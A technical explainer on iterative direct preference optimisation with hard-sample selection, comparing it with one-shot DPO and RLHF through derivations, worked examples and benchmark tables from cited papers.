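# Iterative direct preference optimisation on hard samples: how it works, how it compares with one-shot DPO and RLHF, and where it fails

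## What do RLHF and a single round of DPO do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a judge preferred, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the goal of an older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO usually makes one pass over a fixed set of comparisons. Iterative DPO works in rounds, each using new answers from the latest version of the model, and some variants focus each round on hard samples, the examples that the model still gets wrong. Iterative DPO reuses nearly all of the single-round method, which itself comes from RLHF.

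### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model being trained. Pre-training on huge amounts of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3) produces a policy that continues documents plausibly but does not yet answer questions well.

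The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student must reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a courteous reply with an apology and a new deadline. A preference pair adds a second, worse answer to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. In the example, the worse answer advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to cope. The better answer is called the chosen one and the worse answer the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A pair also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration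 lacks.

### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

RLHF first turns the pairs into a scoring function and then trains the policy to score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the classic method. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, and each ranking can be split into pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so preference data is noisy even before training.

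The scoring function is the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an answer. To fit it, researchers assume that rewards govern preferences through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that people choose the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap between rewards. DPO relies on this fact.

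A policy that simply maximised the reward model's score would soon produce answers unlike any that the labellers saw, where the score is unreliable. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model itself:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical. A value of 5 means that the policy's own answers are typically about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of KL. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety in the answers, since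 without it the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring ones.

InstructGPT's third step optimises this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes tokens more probable if they led to a better result than expected. It also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain. This keeps any single step from making the policy much worse. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory.

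Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. PPO and GRPO are both forms of online RL, in which the policy generates the training data as it changes. Where a verifier can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests, the reward can come from that check instead of from human preferences.

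### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and observed that it has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, maximising reward minus β times the divergence is the same as minimising the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) / β

This is the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). If that denominator summed to one over all answers, the average would itself be a KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions coincide. Dividing by the sum, Z(x), makes it so, and the best policy follows:

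π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

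So a reward is, up to a constant for each prompt, β times the log-ratio between the best policy and the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting the trainable policy in the place of the best one, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss for a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r:

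loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

The quantity inside σ is the implicit reward margin, which is β times the difference between how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer and how much it has raised that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function compatible with Bradley–Terry has an equivalent that can be written as β times the log of the ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability.

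In practice, DPO is much lighter to run than PPO because it has no separate reward model and the policy generates nothing during training. Each pair needs four log-probabilities, two of which come from the frozen reference model and can be computed once in advance. However, the equivalence to RLHF holds at the optimum, which a training run on a finite set of pairs may not reach. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem establishes how much a given fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

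DPO keeps the constant β from the RLHF objective. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because the loss multiplies the gap in log-ratios by β, so a smaller gap is enough to reach a given margin. For example, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 at β = 0.1 but only 2 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says that the data and β together fix how far DPO's solution lies from the reference model, whereas online RL applies its penalty to freshly sampled answers at every step.

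### Which pairs move the model most

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which each training step moves the model, shows how DPO treats its own mistakes. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, β times an answer's log-ratio, the gradient for one pair is

−β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) )

The last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) is a weight between 0 and 1. It exceeds one half when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and shrinks towards zero as the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin.

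With β = 0.1, a pair on which training has gone well might have log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. A log-ratio of +2 means that the policy gives the answer about seven times the probability that the reference model does. The margin for this pair is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. A misranked pair with log-ratios of −3 for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one has a margin of 0.1 × (−3 − 2) = −0.5.

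| Pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ranked correctly | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Ranked wrongly | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The misranked pair has nearly one and a half times the weight of the other. DPO therefore emphasises hard pairs even when the data hasn't been selected for difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word.

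The emphasis is weak, however. At β = 0.1, the weight reaches 0.9 only when the rejected answer's log-ratio exceeds the chosen one's by about 22. The weight also measures change since the start of training rather than difficulty itself. At the first step, every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model gives the rejected answer a thousand times the probability of the chosen one. Weighting can only redistribute effort among the pairs in the dataset, so a mistake that appears in no pair gets no weight.

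The margin on a training curve can widen even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin, 0.3, as +2 and −1, but in the first case the policy has made the chosen answer less probable than it was. In Lambert's run on a one-billion-parameter model, the margin widened while the chosen answers could still lose probability.

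### Why a fixed set of pairs goes stale

One-shot DPO, which many papers call offline DPO, runs this procedure once on pairs collected beforehand. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both answers in each pair, so the data matches the policy when training starts. Most practitioners instead reuse a public dataset, so the data doesn't match the policy even at the start. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) plots numerical representations of answers from an offline dataset and of answers the model generates, and finds that the two form separate clusters.

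Training then widens the gap. The policy becomes very unlikely to produce some of the rejected answers, and lowering their probability further achieves little. Meanwhile, it may develop new faults that no pair in the dataset shows. The remedy is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish the options by how many updates pass before the model that generates the answers is refreshed. One-shot DPO never refreshes it, fully online training does so after every update, and iterative DPO falls in between, often resetting the reference model between rounds as well. The InstructGPT paper, which predates DPO, notes that the reward-model and PPO steps can be repeated on comparisons from the current best policy, though most of its own comparisons came from the supervised models.

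*DeepSeekMath* shows fairly clearly how stale samples affect training over time. It used a simpler method than DPO, sampling answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones. One version sampled from the initial SFT model throughout, the other from the current policy. On two mathematics benchmarks, they performed about equally early in training, while the two sources still resembled each other, but the version with fresh samples was clearly better later. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, tested the source of the answers with DPO itself. The nine-billion-parameter EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. When trained on answers from another model, aya-3B, it never gained more than 1.7 points and often showed no gain or a slight loss. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality, although aya-3B is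 also much smaller, which makes the comparison slightly less clear.

Theoretical results also favour on-policy rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much data any learner needs if it samples only from the starting model, and shows that on-policy rounds can need exponentially less. The bound is for the worst case, so it is little help in estimating how much less useful a particular dataset is because it came from an earlier model.

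### Win rates, and what length does to them

Measuring progress is simple in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. For open-ended requests, researchers mostly report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline's. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, for instance, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

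AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, is the most common benchmark in this literature. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the baseline answers and acts as the judge. A model that equals the baseline scores 50%. However, the judge favours long answers. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was instructed to be concise and 64.3% when it was instructed to give as much detail as possible.

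Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still affects the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's score between 23% and 29%. A gap of a few points between two training methods can therefore be an artefact of style, and even a large gap shows which answers the judge prefers, which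 may not be the accurate ones.

### DPO in a current pipeline

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a modern example of training with a single round of DPO. Its developers publish the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning model with 32 billion parameters went through SFT on about 2.25 million examples, then one pass of DPO over 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a pool of roughly 100,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage uses a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty. Verifiers check mathematics, code and compliance with precise instructions, and a language model judges general chat.

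The DPO pairs are entirely off-policy because both answers come from another developer's models. For each prompt, the chosen answer comes from Qwen 3 32B, a strong model, and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Further supervised training on the strong model's answers made Olmo worse, but DPO on pairs that matched the same kind of answers with much weaker ones made it better. Olmo's developers take this as evidence that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

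| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RL, 750 steps | After RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

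In these scores from Ettinger and colleagues, one round of DPO on another developer's answers adds 4.5 points in mathematics and 6.1 in programming, so stale data can still help when the pairs contrast strongly enough. DPO lowers the score on precise instructions by 3.3 points, but reinforcement learning then raises it above its level before DPO. On factual recall and AlpacaEval, however, reinforcement learning erases all of DPO's gains. The developers also found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

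Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 developers, thinks that DPO can now produce a good model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the engineering capacity to use methods that can produce better models. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. His list of recent models trained with DPO includes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which still used offline DPO, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which was trained with DPO on partly refreshed data before its final stage of reinforcement learning.

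## How is a repeated DPO loop built?

Iterative DPO usually keeps the DPO loss and changes where the pairs come from. The procedure differs little from one paper to the next. The version below follows Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, widened to cover other judges:

1. Take a set of prompts.
2. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current model.
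3. Score the answers with a judge, which may be a person, a reward model, another language model or a verifier.
4. Pair a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, and skip any prompt whose answers all score the same.
5. Train the current model on these pairs with DPO.
6. Make the newly trained model the current model and return to step 1.

Each step leaves something to decide, and two recipes from 2024 made nearly opposite decisions.

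### A recipe for problems with known answers

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to Llama-2-70B-Chat, a general chat model from Meta. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 training examples. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one, and nothing checked the reasoning.

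The researchers sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect lists, and added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct list so that it was never empty. They went through both lists in parallel to form ten pairs per problem. Problems that the model always solved produced no pairs, because they had no incorrect solutions. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Training started from the previous round's model, which also served as the reference model, and used β = 0.1.

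Pang and colleagues also added a term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_c|x) / |y_c|

Here |y_c| is the length of the chosen answer in tokens, and α, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the new term. The term is a negative log-likelihood (NLL), the quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimises. It counters DPO's tendency to let the chosen answer become less probable. On GSM8K, the first round reached 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it.

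| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

These scores are low by current standards. The first round produced 60% to 80% of the total gain on each test, and the fourth round on GSM8K added only half a point. More data alone doesn't explain the later gains, since a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, below the score after two ordinary rounds.

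Later work suggests that the NLL term is useful only under some conditions. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve problems with the help of a Python interpreter. When the model had first gone through thorough supervised fine-tuning, adding the term lowered its final GSM8K score from 83.9% to 81.7%. When the model had been fine-tuned for only 100 steps, the term raised its first-round score from 57.8% to 61.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from the term with Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen answers did not lose much probability even without it. So the term seems to help most when the model has had little training on the task, as in the original experiment.

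### A recipe for open-ended chat

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a loop for requests that have no single right answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B themselves and trained a reward model on public preference datasets to stand in for human judges. In each of three rounds, the model generated several answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, so mixing the two gives more varied answers. The reward model then picked the best and worst answer to each prompt.

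| Choice | Pang and colleagues, on GSM8K | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Comparison with the known answer | Reward model |
| Pairs | Ten correct–incorrect pairs per prompt | Best against worst, one pair per prompt |
| Prompts | The same 7,500 in every round | 20,000 new ones in every round |
| Old pairs | Discarded | Kept |
| Reference model | The previous round's model | The SFT model throughout |
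| Rounds | Four | Three, keeping the best on a validation set |

In the algorithm as Dong and colleagues write it, each round trains on all the pairs collected so far. Earlier versions restarted from the SFT model every round, but Dong and colleagues continued from the latest model, which halved the training time without making the results worse. They describe this as using the same data in a different order. We would expect training time to halve if each round trained only on its 20,000 new pairs, because three rounds would then process 60,000 pairs instead of 120,000 (20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000).

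The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.2% after SFT to 31.3%, while one-shot DPO reached 22.5%.

### Judges, pairs and the number of samples

The result depends heavily on how the answers are scored. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with another public one, UltraRM-13B, the final win rate was 20.7%, below that of their one-shot baseline. A loop can also score answers with DPO's own implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with a separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the implicit reward was less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and answers, which a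 loop keeps producing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the separate reward model accounts for a substantial part of iterative DPO's advantage over the one-shot method.

The judge's scores also determine which pairs are possible. A reward model ranks all K answers, so researchers usually pair the best with the worst. This maximises the contrast within the pair, but it also selects the answers that the reward model is most likely to have badly misjudged. A verifier usually gives only a pass or a fail, so Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. They saw no substantial change when they trained on every possible correct–incorrect pair, so extra pairs from the same answers seem to add little.

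Checks on final answers let some bad reasoning through. A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question, for example, is right a quarter of the time. *Building Math Agents* therefore discards solutions in which the model ignored an error in its code but still gave the right answer. Programming has the opposite problem when tests are generated automatically, because a wrong test may reject a correct program. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) accept a chosen program if it passes enough of the tests and clearly more than the rejected program does.

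The number of samples per prompt, K, matters most for hard prompts. If the model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95^K, which is 26% for 6 samples, 46% for 12 and 79% for 30. In *Building Math Agents*, 6 samples covered 60% of the prompts in the first round, 12 covered 83% and 30 covered 92.5%. Final accuracy on MATH was 49.2% with 6 samples and 51.2% with either 12 or 30, so the extra sampling needed to cover the last prompts brought no measurable gain, at least in this experiment.

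### New prompts and old pairs

Reusing the same prompts is simple and lets the model retry problems it failed earlier, but the supply of useful pairs shrinks as the model improves. On ARC-Challenge, Pang and colleagues obtained about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they raised the temperature in the last round to get more wrong answers. They suggest that the fixed set of prompts limits how much the loop can learn.

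New prompts avoid this limit if there is a way to judge the answers. Jiao and colleagues labelled hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems without human annotation. They first used GPT-4o's answers as the answer key, and later used the most common answer among the model's own samples. Using these two sources in the reverse order worked less well. If each round uses a separate set of prompts, however, the loop never returns to a problem that the model got wrong.

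Old pairs add variety but gradually become off-policy as the model changes. Pang and colleagues discarded theirs, though they note that keeping them might have helped. An experiment in *Building Math Agents* supports limited reuse when fresh answers lack variety. One version sampled all 30 answers from the current model, and another took 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. The mixed version ended at 51.2% on MATH, compared with 49.5% for the purely on-policy version, which stopped improving in the third round. By then, 76% of the sampled solutions were correct, up from 47% in the first round, and they had become more alike.

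### A fixed or an updated reference model

With a fixed reference model, every round works towards the same target, the policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). New samples can bring the model closer to this target, but they don't move it. With an updated reference model, the target moves. Suppose that the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum exactly. The first round multiplies each answer's probability by exp( r/β ), up to normalisation. The second round does so again, starting from the result of the first. After T rounds, the policy is

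π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( T · r(x, y) / β )

where π_0 is the initial model. This is what a single round would give with β divided by T. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore aim for the same policy as one round at about 0.033. Real training doesn't reach these optima, but the formula shows why updating the reference model weakens the overall restraint. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round and puts no limit on the total.

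For mathematics, updating the reference model, which restrains training less than keeping it fixed, seems to help. In *Building Math Agents*, the SFT model scored 77.5% on GSM8K and 46.1% on MATH. Three rounds with a fixed reference model raised these scores to 79.9% and 48.0%, and three rounds with an updated one raised them to 83.9% and 51.2%. The paper's explanation is that a check on the final answer is more accurate than a reward model for chat, so optimising hard against it is less risky. Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model for mathematics, because without updates the answers in their fully online runs could become very short. For chat, they and Dong and colleagues kept it fixed and still obtained large gains.

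Updating the reference model can carry mistakes into later rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences have distorted one round's model, using that model as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective. A small β increases this risk. In *Building Math Agents*, β = 0.01 gave the largest improvement in the first round, but the model quickly lost variety and finished at 81.7% on GSM8K, compared with 83.9% for β = 0.1. The best setting for one-shot DPO may therefore be wrong for a loop, where each model also has to generate the next round's data.

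Updating the reference model doesn't require sampling new answers. *sDPO* (2024) splits an existing dataset into parts, trains on them in turn, and uses the model from each step as the reference for the next. A comparison between an iterative method and one-shot DPO may therefore combine the effect of new answers with the effect of updating the reference model.

### What resetting does to hard examples

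The DPO loss gives more weight to misranked pairs, but resetting the reference model stops this emphasis from building up over rounds. The reset returns every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, as at the start of one-shot training.

Suppose a round ends with a misranked pair at a weight of 0.62 and a correctly ranked pair at 0.43. If both pairs return in the next round with a reset reference model, both start at 0.5, and the loss no longer reflects which one was hard. Differences in weight reappear as the model learns some pairs faster than others, but the next reset removes them too.

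With a fixed reference model, old pairs keep their old margins. For newly sampled answers, the margin shows only how the policy has changed since the SFT stage, not how difficult the pair is. *Pre-DPO* (2025) deliberately uses the reference model to set the weights. It trains a model once, then trains the initial model again with the first result as the reference. The pairs therefore start with unequal weights, but the larger weights go to pairs whose chosen answer the new reference already strongly prefers. These are mostly pairs that the first run learned well, so this method does not target the remaining errors either.

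A loop that resets its reference model must therefore target hard examples through the data, by choosing which prompts to sample and which pairs to keep. The basic loop already does some of this, since a problem that the model always solves produces no pairs. It also drops every problem that the model never solves, unless a human-written solution is available. Selecting hard examples more precisely requires some measure of difficulty.

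### When to stop

None of these recipes has a theoretical stopping rule. Researchers fix a small number of rounds and use held-out data to choose among the resulting models. Pang and colleagues set aside 1,000 training problems to decide how many steps to run in each round, then retrained with those problems included. *Building Math Agents* tests the model every 50 steps and usually finds the best version after 150 to 600 steps.

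Gains tend to shrink quickly. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the first round with a separate reward model raised the win rate by 3.5 points and the second raised it by 0.3. For chat, a rising reward is a poor reason to continue training, because the model may just be writing longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted the reward for length before choosing a checkpoint.

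### From one-shot to fully online training

When one-shot, iterative and online DPO use the same loss and judge, they differ mainly in s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. It ranges from 1 for fully online DPO to infinity for one-shot DPO. The rounds described above use values from a few hundred to 5,000, the maximum in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied s while training Llama 3.1 8B in separate runs for mathematics and chat. They scored the mathematics answers with a verifier and the chat answers with a reward model.

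| Model that generates the answers | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Never refreshed (one-shot) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 |
| Refreshed every update (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |

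Most of the benefit comes from refreshing the model at all. On Math500, the three refreshed versions score within about 1.7 points of each other, with standard errors of about 1.2 points each. On chat, the researchers found s = 100 too unstable with their settings, perhaps because they used only 1,000 prompts and 32 updates already covered the whole set. Even s = 100 refreshes the model much more often than most iterative DPO does, so these results don't establish that a round of several thousand updates would do as well.

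### What the loop costs

One-shot DPO on a public dataset requires no sampling, but a loop has to generate and judge far more answers than it trains on. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues generated 30 solutions for each of 7,500 problems, or about 225,000 solutions per round. *Building Math Agents* generated 600,000 solutions per round from 20,000 prompts to get 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. Dong and colleagues report 8 answers per prompt in one place and 16 in another, so each round of 20,000 prompts required either 160,000 or 320,000 answers.

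Comparing a final answer with a known one takes almost no compute. A reward model must process every answer once. A judge that compares answers in pairs needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair among 8 answers, and 120 among 16, which is one reason Dong and colleagues used a reward model. The total compute is still manageable for a small model. The main experiment in *Building Math Agents* took one to two days on eight A100 GPUs, with eight more for sampling and evaluation.

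Refreshing the generating model less often makes sampling easier to organise. If the model stays the same for 100 updates, many machines can produce the answers for all 100 in parallel while training continues. In fully online training, each update has to wait for answers from the latest model. Zhang and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a separate preference model on the original pairs and using its estimated probabilities as soft labels for a single round of offline training. In their tests, this performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%.

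## How does the loop find the examples the model gets wrong?

A basic loop collects mistakes as a by-product of sampling. Whenever the sampled answers to a prompt differ in quality, one of the worse ones can become a rejected answer. To target mistakes in a round, researchers need a measure of difficulty, and they call prompts, pairs and individual wrong answers "hard".

### Three things called hard

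A hard prompt is one with a low pass rate, such as a problem that the current model gets right on only one attempt in eight. Suppose the problem asks for the final price of a $50 coat after a shop reduces it by 20% and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The correct answer is $44. A hard negative is a wrong answer that is close to right or to which the model assigns a high probability, such as a solution that correctly reduces the price to $40 but then adds 10% of the original $50 to get $45. An answer of $5,000 would be an easy negative. A hard pair is a chosen and a rejected answer that the model ranks in the wrong order, or learns to rank correctly only late in training.

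These properties don't always occur together. A model may rarely solve a problem yet learn within a few training steps to rank a correct solution above a wrong one. A request that any model can handle may still yield a hard pair if the two answers are about equally good or the judge has mislabelled them. A loop can save compute by choosing prompts before it generates most of the answers, but it can choose pairs and negatives only after sampling.

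### Hard prompts and the pass rate

Where a verifier exists, the usual measure of a prompt's difficulty is its pass rate, the fraction of K sampled answers that are correct. The loop already samples answers for each prompt in the round, so measuring their pass rates needs no extra sampling.

A pair needs at least one correct and one incorrect answer. If the true pass rate is p and the samples are independent, all K answers are correct with probability p^K and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore

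chance of a usable pair = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| True pass rate | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 0% or 100%, the loop cannot get both a correct and an incorrect answer, however many the model samples. Skipping prompts the model always solves loses little, but the model may have the most to learn from those it never solves. Unless someone supplies the missing solutions, as Pang and colleagues did, the loop therefore trains more on moderately hard prompts than on the hardest ones.

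With few samples, the measured pass rate is also noisy. A prompt with a true pass rate of 50% gets between three and five correct answers out of eight only 71% of the time. The lowest measurable rate above zero is 12.5%, so when a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time produces a pair, its measured pass rate is at least two and a half times its true rate.

### How SAI-DPO chooses prompts

*Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAI-DPO (self-aware iterative data persistent optimization), which selects training examples from a pool of 400,000 mathematics problems. It uses the pass rate to find weak topics as well as hard problems.

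The topics need preparing only once. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lists the knowledge that each problem requires. For the domain of tan(arcsin(x²)), for instance, the list is trigonometric functions, inverse trigonometric functions, and domain and range. A small embedding model turns each list into a vector, and the k-means algorithm, which groups nearby vectors, divides the pool into 150 clusters. Each round then goes as follows:

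1. Draw a probe subset of about 1% of the data, with the same mix of clusters as the whole pool, and sample eight answers to each problem from the current model.
2. Keep the solvable band, which is the problems with between one and seven correct answers.
3. Rank these problems by difficulty. Fewer correct answers means harder. More reasoning steps break ties, and longer answers break any that remain.
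4. Take the hardest half as the error set.
5. Give each cluster a weight equal to its share of the data × (its number of errors + 1), and divide by the sum of the weights to get sampling shares.
6. Select training problems according to these shares, sample eight answers to each, drop the problems that are all right or all wrong, and train with DPO on the hardest 70% of the rest.

The "errors" here are problems in the harder half of the band, so the model has solved each at least once. Adding 1 to each cluster's error count keeps clusters with no errors from disappearing.

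Suppose a pool of 1,000 problems has three clusters, and the probe finds 20 errors. (That takes a probe of at least 40 problems, more than 1%, but it keeps the numbers small.)

| Cluster | Problems | Errors | Weight | Sampling share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 23% |
| B | 300 | 8 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 42% |
| C | 200 | 10 | 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 | 34% |

Cluster A drops from half of the data to less than a quarter, while C rises from 20% to 34%. B still gets the largest share, although C has more errors and fewer problems.

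That happens because cluster size counts twice. The probe has the same mix of clusters as the pool, so a large cluster produces more errors even when the model is no weaker there, and the formula then multiplies by size again. Two clusters of 500 and 200 problems with the same error rate might show 10 and 4 errors. Their weights would be 5.5 and 1.0, although the first is only 2.5 times as large. The weight therefore reflects both the model's error rate on a cluster and the cluster's size. Rao and colleagues use absolute counts deliberately, to maintain performance on the most common topics.

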